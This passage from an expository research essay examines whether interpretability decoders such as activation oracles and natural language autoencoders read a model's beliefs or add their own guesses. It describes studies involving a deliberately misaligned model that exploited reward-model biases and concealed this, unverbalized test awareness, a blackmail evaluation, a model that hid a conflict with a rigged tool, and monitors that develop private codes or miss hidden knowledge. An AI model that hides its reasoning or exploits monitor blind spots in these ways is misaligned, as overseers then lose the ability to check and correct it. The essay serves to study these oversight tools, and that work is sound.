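Researchers can also edit a fact in a model's weights and see what else changes in its output. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for small, targeted edits of this kind and used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model could continue some related sentences in line with the new location, for instance by describing Roman landmarks near the tower. But Makelov and colleagues cite later research showing that editing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it.

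In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used 5,000 edits to test whether edited models also update related facts. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Methods that edited the weights often failed to produce such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. If a decoder finds "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in an edited model, it is therefore risky to infer that the model also believes the tower is in Italy.

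In October 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues published *Believe It or Not*, which measures how deeply models believe implanted facts. They tested whether a fact affected answers several logical steps away, whether the model still affirmed it when challenged or asked to examine it critically, and whether the model represented it like a genuine belief, as measured by probes. Targeted edits to the weights did poorly on these tests. Training on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often worked well, but implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine beliefs.

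Prompting also failed to produce deep belief in these tests, even though it succeeded at producing ripple effects. Both results are possible because a model can reason correctly from a statement it does not accept, as people do when they follow a story or suppose something for the sake of argument. A model told in a prompt that the tower is in Rome may work out that it is in Italy, then abandon both claims when challenged. So even a decoder that identifies every inference correctly could be wrong to call the conclusion a belief.

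Models can also infer more from their training than any single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could define the function and compute its inverse. These abilities were unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

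The reversal curse therefore doesn't show that facts in the weights never combine. Training can build a conclusion from hundreds of scattered examples and still leave a single sentence usable in only one direction. One reason may be that the many examples all push the weights towards the same hidden fact, whereas training on "A is B" doesn't require the model to produce A when given B. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tried to supply this missing training. They had a model draw inferences from its training documents while the documents were in the prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. This substantially improved its performance on reversals and other deductions.

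The resulting model may be able to reverse facts that its predecessor could not, so the results for GPT-3 or GPT-4 should not be used as rules for decoding newer systems. Researchers would have to test the system they want to decode, with separate tests for facts in the prompt and facts in the weights, and for each direction of an inference. If a system reliably reverses family relationships in its prompt, a decoder that finds "Ana is Ben's mother" there can reasonably add that the system takes Ben to be Ana's child. If the system learned the same fact in training but has not been shown to reverse it, the decoder should report only the direction it found.

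## What do language-model decoders add of their own?

A linear probe can add only a little to the activations it reads, because it just computes a weighted sum. Some newer decoders are complete language models that output English. They encode general knowledge, such as which foods people tend to eat in which countries, and the fact that people abroad usually cannot open office doors. Researchers therefore need to determine how much of a decoder's output comes from the activations and how much comes from the decoder's own knowledge and reasoning.

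### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model they want to read, which is called the target. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own processing, they take the target's activation *v*, scale it to the length of the oracle's activation *h*, and add the two together:

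*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The oracle then continues as usual and outputs an answer.

Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Some are about instructions that the target received, such as an order to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after the passage that produced the activations. Researchers can check all these answers without knowing anything about the target's beliefs. But the training rewards a correct answer equally if the oracle guessed it instead of reading it from the activations.

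Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often answer wrongly, and that they tend to answer even when their confidence is low, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp estimate an oracle's confidence from outside, for instance by checking how often twenty sampled answers agree. This helps identify unreliable answers, but an oracle that always makes the same guess would also give the same answer twenty times.

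### Describing an activation without a question

A natural language autoencoder receives no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, as follows:

1. They record an activation *h* from the target at one layer and position, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
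3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that ends at the layer *h* came from, reads only *z* and outputs a list of numbers, R(*z*).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring R(*z*) closer to *h*, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two lists:

L = E ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖².

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. The fraction of variance explained is

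FVE = 1 − L / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gets this down to 0.15, it explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variance.

This process cannot start from plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both halves train on these descriptions, which typically brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reconstruction training then raises it to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

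So before the verbalizer gets any reward for reconstruction, it has learned to write what another language model would guess from the text. Later training can correct those guesses only where that improves the reconstruction. The score measures how closely two lists of numbers match, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are true. The belief an overseer most wants to know about could also be in the unexplained 30% of the variance.

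*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, deliberately implausible descriptions for its warm start. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for an NLA with an ordinary warm start. But a language model acting as judge rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. The ordinary NLA had started at 21%, so reconstruction training made its descriptions less plausible. An NLA can evidently get a good reconstruction score with very few true statements, though NLAs for larger models may do better.

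### Answering without the activation

A simple test for overreach is to remove the activation and see whether the decoder's answers get worse. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier evaluations of decoders. In one category, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the decoder has to name the country's currency.

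They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model without extra training, and a trained decoder that was a forerunner of activation oracles. They compared both with an ordinary language model that was given the target's input text and the question, but no activations.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 64% | 61% |
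| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Li and colleagues also showed how a decoder could succeed without finding any of the target's knowledge. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to a language model and asked it the same questions. The language model's accuracy was comparable to the trained decoder's in most categories. A decoder might similarly recover the word "Japan" from an activation and supply "yen" from its own knowledge, even if the target never represented a currency.

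A decoder that matches the text-only model may work this way, but the target may well have represented the yen too, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their quantitative tests, so they use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

### Facts that only one model knows

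A better test uses facts that only the target or only the decoder has learned. Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained targets on biographies of these people, then had decoders answer questions about the people using the targets' activations.

In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with a Portuguese-sounding name might come from Brazil. The trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the attributes and trained a new target on the shuffled facts, and the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned, because the decoder gave the attributes that usually go with such names. When the researchers made up the names and attributes entirely, both decoders scored zero.

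They also reversed the test by training the decoder on the made-up people and leaving the target ignorant of them. A faithful decoder would have scored zero. The trained decoder gave the person's made-up favourite food 45% of the time and their made-up country 12% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses. Either way, the result is direct evidence of overreach, because the target had never encountered the made-up facts and the answers had to come from the decoder.

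Decoders can still find information that is in neither the text nor their own training. Karvonen and colleagues adapted a 2025 version of this test for activation oracles. They trained each oracle on the original target, then used it to read a copy that had later learned shuffled facts about 100 invented people. The copy's prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

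In another test, the researchers used 20 models trained in previous work to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The target's prompts and replies did not reveal the word, and the oracle had not learned it in training, so its success depended on the activations.

Even so, the oracle may have inferred part of the answer itself. If an activation carries ideas related to tides and the night sky, the oracle could guess "moon" even though the activation does not represent that word. The answer is still correct in this case, because the target does know the word. In another case, the same kind of guess could attribute to the target a belief it lacks.

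The source of an answer is harder to trace when the decoder starts with the target's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. That model's training had included text about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. As the NLA's training progressed, its descriptions referred to reward-model biases more often and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training data contained no text about the study.

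The researchers interpret this as drawing out the model's hidden knowledge. But they had made the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer started with this knowledge and could have added it to any description. The NLAs they trained at a later layer are evidence against this explanation, because they often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer had simply been repeating its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have made less difference. Something in the earlier layer's activation apparently prompted the references, though the verbalizer may still have supplied details such as the name of the university.

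### False details in free descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract claims about the input text from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, and to judge whether the text supported each claim. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or details. For example, one description correctly placed a text among Korean historical records, but also mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

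In the NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though a description with fewer errors should have more room for useful information. The increase in unsupported details that Lek and colleagues report occurred in NLAs for three open-model families, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. More training can also make an NLA less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled a model, and detect that a model was making something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but extended training made it worse on some.

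Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could identify false claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The second result suggests why training does not eliminate such errors. If a text is about a dynasty, naming the wrong king may still move the reconstruction closer to the activation, so the verbalizer gets a reward for it. These differences hold on average but are too noisy to verify individual claims.

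True claims were also more likely to recur when the researchers ran the NLA at the last ten positions of a text, so they trust themes and repeated claims more than isolated details. This is sensible, but repeated descriptions are not independent evidence. The same verbalizer writes all of them, and it may add a false detail at one position and again at the next for the same reason. The researchers could also establish these patterns only for claims about the input text. Nobody has shown that a repeated claim about what the model believes is more likely to be true.

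### Descriptions with one false claim

A person using a description for oversight has to distinguish a true account of the activation from a similar false one. NLA training rewards a description when the activation can be reconstructed from it, but never requires this distinction, because it doesn't compare the description with other candidates. Denamganaï tested how much this matters for a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

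For each of 40 conversations, the test used the NLA's own reconstructor to convert competing descriptions into activations, then ranked the descriptions by how closely their activations matched the real one. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human overseer cannot interpret.

When the competing descriptions came from other conversations, the right one won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another language model alter the right description so that one claim became false. In one case, it changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. Against the altered versions, the original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the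 50% expected from guessing.

The geometry explains this result. The reconstruction normally misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Someone who is 22 miles from a town and walks 1.6 miles at right angles to the road is only about 0.06 miles farther away. The false claims increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalized a change in style far more than a false statement.

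This comparison assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. NLA descriptions contain many false claims, so some originals were probably wrong on the point that the rival changed. In those cases the reconstructor would be comparing two false statements, and a result near 50% would not show that it fails to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. Denamganaï acknowledges that the assumption sidesteps the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A stricter test would first check each original claim against the conversation.

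The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. Denamganaï had not yet tested how well a judge with only the transcript would do. The experiment does not show whether claims about what the model plans or believes would be easier or harder for the reconstructor to distinguish. It does show that a description can pick out one activation from many while giving little assurance that each of its details is true.

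### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the activation by relating it to certain words, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, the second part could be missing or false without affecting the score.

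In practice, the second part will often change the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score then rewards it for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. The experiment included only claims about the input, so it provides no direct evidence about explanations of what the model was doing.

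Their conclusion is only about what the score can establish, so the explanations may still be true. In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed another method to confirm this explanation. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much different features inside a model contribute to its output.

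Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test descriptions by editing them. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

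This experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. The change contains the idea of a mouse, so it might make Claude more likely to write "mouse" even if Claude had not been planning to. The edit itself would then cause the effect, as with the dormant pathways in the three-unit network.

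A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers edited the decoder's description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers more often, so the edit did not simply promote a word it contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld respond that the edit may work like a new instruction, so the original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

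Šekrst and Geld propose changing how people use NLAs rather than abandoning them. They suggest reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of each description separately, and treating an explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. They also want users to report how often the NLA's checkable claims are false, and to require stronger evidence when acting on a mistake would be harmful.

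### Does reading one activation prevent overreach?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not encode. But because the verbalizer receives only one activation, they suggest it is less able to do so than a decoder that sees the whole conversation. They contrast this with asking the model afterwards whether it thinks it is being tested. The model could then reread the conversation and combine clues it had not combined before, as Network B would if asked who had opened the door.

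Some evidence supports this argument. Li and colleagues could reconstruct the input text accurately from all the activations in a layer, but much less accurately from a single activation. If a verbalizer cannot recover most of the clues, it has fewer to combine.

A single activation can still contain a lot. In Denamganaï's experiments, an NLA description was enough about 95% of the time to pick out the right activation from 40 candidates. NLA descriptions also sometimes quote the input word for word. If one activation contained all three of Network C's contents, a verbalizer could combine them to conclude that Ana opened the door, and reading only that activation would not prevent the error.

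Limiting the input gives a decoder less opportunity to combine facts, but may make it more likely to invent them. A verbalizer with only part of the information has to guess more than a decoder that can see the whole conversation, and it may fill in the rest from what usually goes with it, as the decoder does for Network D. The invented chronicle is an example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their argument as speculation, and these results do not settle whether the restriction helps overall.

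### Does it help not to ask?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a decoder's unprompted statements are stronger evidence than its answers to questions, because a question can suggest an answer. Rewording a question changed the scores of their own question-answering decoders by up to about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one decoder invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

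*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how hard it is to ask a neutral question. It asks an activation oracle whether the target believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the scores for the two answers. It averages the scores over both orders of the options, so a preference for the option mentioned last should cancel out. But the question still suggests in either order that the target has a belief about this. If the target has none, the comparison will usually favour one answer anyway.

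The best example of a useful unprompted statement comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. NLA descriptions of one such conversation referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five conversations in different languages, the descriptions consistently referred to the language Claude would later reply in, and almost never to other foreign languages. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. An oracle would have needed a question about the user's language, which nobody had reason to ask.

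However, a decoder can be biased toward certain answers even when it is given no question. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used NLAs to describe how further training had changed several models, each associated with a different word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was the wrong answer.

How much an unprompted statement counts as evidence depends on how often the decoder makes it when it is false. This rate is 0.4 for "book", so the word is at most 2.5 times as likely to appear in a description when it is right as when it is wrong. A reference to Russian is much stronger evidence if the decoder almost never mentions Russian in other conversations. Researchers should therefore measure the false-positive rate of each statement they want to rely on.

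### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether NLAs can detect when Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested but does not say so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its judgments agreed with those of two researchers 97% of the time on a sample of 186. This agreement confirms that the grader understood the descriptions, but not that they were accurate about Claude.

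Because they could not observe Claude's belief, the researchers changed conditions that should affect it:

- They compared tests with ordinary use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was 4%, or 2 of 50.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.
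- They computed a direction in Claude's activations from the difference between prompts that announced a test and similar prompts that didn't. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.

These results show that the descriptions depend on something in Claude that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be a representation of artificial prompts or of a benchmark's format. If the activation represents an exam-style chemistry question, the verbalizer may itself infer that Claude is being tested. Its descriptions would then mention tests less often after the researchers rewrote the question as a request from a chemist, just as they would if Claude's belief had changed. Similarly, the two coding sessions that counted as aware were both conversations about designing tests, so the measure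 apparently picked up their topic rather than a belief that Claude was being tested.

The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed Claude's activations directly. Adding the direction may just have put the idea of a test into the activation, which the verbalizer then described. But on three tests where Claude sometimes voiced suspicion, subtracting the direction reduced both the voiced suspicion and the awareness that the NLA measured. This suggests that the NLA responds to something that also influences what Claude says about being tested. The evidence of belief would be stronger if the same change also affected behaviour that depends on whether the situation is real, such as Claude's willingness to take a harmful action.

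A transcript counts as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the percentages should not be read as probabilities that Claude holds the belief. If the verbalizer falsely mentioned tests in one description out of every thousand, independently at each position, the chance of at least one false mention in a transcript would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

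### What decoders leave out

A decoder can also leave out something that the system represents. In one evaluation, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected this. Part of the reason is that the sample covered only 50 positions in a response of thousands of tokens. But the descriptions did not mention a test even at positions next to Claude's explicit remarks about one.

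A decoder can also learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. Such an oracle often became worse at reporting that word, though it could still report other models' secrets. Probes could find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it but did not appear in its answer.

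If a decoder gives no warning of a belief, an overseer cannot conclude that the system lacks it. The decoder may have failed to report the belief, or the information may be at a layer or position that the decoder did not read. Making a decoder more cautious could increase this risk, because a decoder that outputs only high-confidence claims will make fewer false claims but also miss more true ones. To measure both errors, researchers need cases where they know what a system represents, including some where it represents nothing on the subject.

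## Can training make a decoder stop where the system's knowledge stops?

Training a decoder requires questions with known answers, and these mostly concern ordinary situations in which a guess from context is also right. Suppose developers train a decoder on 1,000 activations from Network D, which records only that somebody opened the door, and label each one with the name of the person who opened it. If Ana opened it 950 times, a decoder that always names her is right 95% of the time. The labels are correct, but D doesn't record who opened the door, so training rewards the decoder for adding its own conclusion.

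More accurate labels would not help, because even a perfect record of who opened the door would not show what D represents. Developers can instead try to make training favor decoders that read the system's representations rather than guess, or look for labels that come from the system itself. Christiano and colleagues tried the first approach by penalizing reporters for how they work as well as for their answers.

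### Penalties on how the reporter works

The penalty is an extra term in the reporter's training loss:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator, which converts the predictor's state into human terms, and the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the footage would, have the same loss on the questions. Training then selects whichever has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a penalty if they can describe one possible predictor for which it favours the human simulator.

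A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. It could be simpler, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, whereas the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. But those definitions may be long. If the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, "person" has to be defined through several levels, from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies. The definitions get longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the human simulator stays the same size.

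One could also penalize computation time, since the human simulator has to infer everything from the footage, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Again, a large predictor can reverse this advantage. If it has 10¹³ variables, looking up even a simple fact may mean reading a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because harder situations make inference from footage slower while the translator can keep reusing the predictor's work. They cannot rule out a training set so demanding that honest translation is the fastest way to answer. However, the situations would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the translator. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both.

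### Cells and gliders

Both failures occur in an example that Christiano and colleagues base on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours becomes live, and all other cells die or stay dead.

In the example, this grid is the entire physical world, and the predictor assigns a probability to each possible history of the cells. The people in this world cannot see individual cells. They observe only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and have learned to recognize objects from how these totals change. One kind of object, which players of the game call a glider, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. Another, called a blinker, has a size of 3 and moves back and forth.

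Suppose people ask how likely it is that a certain place contains a glider at a certain time. The direct translator answers as follows:

1. It converts "glider" into the corresponding pattern of cells.
2. It looks for that pattern at the given place and time in each history.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the pattern.

The human simulator converts each history into block totals, computes which objects a person would infer from those totals, and outputs the probability the person would assign.

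The translator has to store the whole pattern and check every cell in it, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The length of the rules people use, such as "gliders move diagonally", grows more slowly. The time needed to infer objects from the totals also grows more slowly, if people whose world contains larger objects also observe larger blocks. The difference hardly matters for a five-cell glider, but for objects with millions of cells, the honest reporter could be both longer and slower than the human simulator. Penalizing either length or running time would then wrongly favor the human simulator.

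### Penalties that compare variables, predictors and answers

Developers could also penalize a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the variables it reads. The predictor produces the predicted footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage would be penalized for the predictor's whole computation. The direct translator would be penalized for less, because it needs only the computation up to the point where the predictor infers that a robber took the diamond.

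The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to permanently show a safe diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the tampering. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would finish before an honest reporter and give the wrong answer.

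Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which means nothing in a predictor with other variables. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores these in the same way. However, it could avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and outputting nonsense otherwise. The check requires a stored description of the predictor, which is short if the predictor is simple. For example, the rules of the Game of Life take two sentences, however large the grid. A realistic predictor also has to describe how the world starts out, which is much more complicated, and Christiano and colleagues do not consider the matter completely settled.

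The last penalty in the series is for answers that look suspicious when people compare many situations. Suppose plans with some harmless-looking feature have a 49% chance of leading to camera tampering and, independently, a 1% chance of saving the diamond. Either outcome makes the diamond look safe, so it looks safe about half the time. People do not know why the feature matters, so the human simulator assigns 25% to tampering and 25% to a diamond that really is safe. It assigns only 0.5% to both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage, but if the two were independent the figure would be about 6%. The direct translator assigns 49% to tampering, 1% to a safe diamond and about 0.5% to both, as independence implies.

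An unexplained negative correlation of this kind suggests that a reporter is reasoning backwards from the footage. But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappears, perhaps using a rough model much smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say their argument that a reporter could do this is far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

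### Penalizing a reporter that reads only part of the state

These penalties all target the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues do not apply them to a reporter that overreaches by reading a few easy contents and inferring the rest, but the same reasoning extends to this "partial reader".

Suppose that reading a certain content takes *r* units of computation, and guessing it from contents already read takes *g*. A penalty on computation discourages the guess if *g* is larger than *r*. In Network A, for instance, the conclusion about Ana is already stored, so once a reporter has learned where, reading it may take less computation than combining the three premises.

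The penalty has the opposite effect when reading is harder than guessing. Let *r* be 3, *g* be 1 and λ be 0.1. Guessing instead of reading lowers the penalty by 0.1 × (3 − 1), or 0.2, per question. If each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, guessing gives a lower total loss than reading as long as fewer than 20% of the guesses are wrong, so training can produce a decoder that guesses and is sometimes wrong. Doubling λ raises this limit to 40%.

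The Game of Life has a simple case of this. In one phase, a glider is a row of three live cells with two more live cells above it. A blinker can be the same row with nothing above it. A partial reader that looks only for the row checks three cells instead of nine, and is nearly always right if the training questions rarely involve blinkers. When there is a blinker, it reports a glider, even though the predictor's own cells show a blinker. In an otherwise empty block, a person could tell the two apart from the number of live cells alone, which is 3 for the blinker and 5 for the glider.

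The other penalties have mixed effects on a partial reader:

- A penalty on complexity favours short rules of thumb over long definitions. A language-model decoder already contains many such rules from its original training, so using them adds almost no complexity.
- A penalty on late variables favours whatever the predictor works out early. In the SmartVault, it may represent the screen in front of the camera before it represents the technician behind it. A reporter that answers "thief" on seeing the screen stops sooner than one that keeps reading.
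- A penalty on working with many predictors makes little difference, since a partial reader depends on the details of one predictor just as a translator does.
- Checks across situations are more useful. A reporter that infers a theft from every screen will sometimes have the diamond back on its pedestal an hour later, with no account of how it returned.

Developers can also stage exceptions to the usual pattern, such as harmless technicians behind screens, so that guessing from the pattern is less accurate in training. But they have to identify the pattern first, and they can only stage exceptions they understand well enough to label.

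Partial readers also weaken some practical advice from Christiano and colleagues, who suggest training many reporters with different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will probably act like a human simulator and give reassuring answers, so an alarming answer deserves more trust. But a partial reader may produce an alarming answer that has no basis in what the system knows.

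### What the 2022 contest added

In its contest, the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes for ideas that overcame its existing counterexamples. It then described further counterexamples to those ideas, and several of these counterexamples also apply to decoders that overreach.

Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the many situations that would fit the footage, and describing that situation. Its answers then depend on the activations without describing them. A language-model decoder could likewise make up a different, specific story for every activation, so showing that its output changes with the activation does not rule out confabulation.

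Other proposals penalized reporters for reading too many of the predictor's variables. But for some inputs, determining what people will believe takes fewer variables than determining what is true. The penalty would favor a partial reader even more directly, because a partial reader saves effort by reading less.

Some entrants in the contest also suggested training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, so that each reporter needs only a small change from the last. But a predictor may suddenly acquire a second way of modelling the world, such as tracking whole gliders as well as single cells. It may then be easier to add human simulation for the new part than to learn to translate it. The Center expects the resulting reporter to translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest, which would make it something close to a partial reader.

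The proposal most relevant to current decoders rewards a reporter if another AI can use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that hides extra information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that nobody can check. Natural language autoencoders, which came four years later, are trained with nearly the same reward.

### Private codes and better reconstruction

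Such codes appear in practice. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built small artificial worlds in which every text fills the slots of a fixed template, so the true content of each activation is known exactly. In all five runs with standard NLA training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Changing a coded claim affected the reconstruction 53–89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% of the time with one trained separately. Changing true claims still affected the reconstructions from both.

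One code used a slot the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained its value. The verbalizer still stated a value for it, as it did for every slot. Dingeto also rewarded the verbalizer of a released NLA for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose because the verbalizer learned to structure its sentences differently, and a separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

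Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to do. In a standard NLA it outputs one activation, and its best strategy is to aim for the average of all the activations that fit the description. If every activation has length 1 and their average is μ, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative. But east and west average to zero, as all four directions do, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

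In the new method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough to show that the original was east. The verbalizer gets more reward the more its description helps the reconstructor, across many levels of noise.

To measure the effect, Lek and colleagues had a language model check each claim against the source text. They also tested whether the descriptions revealed if the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

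| Model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Behaviour score, standard NLA | Behaviour score, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
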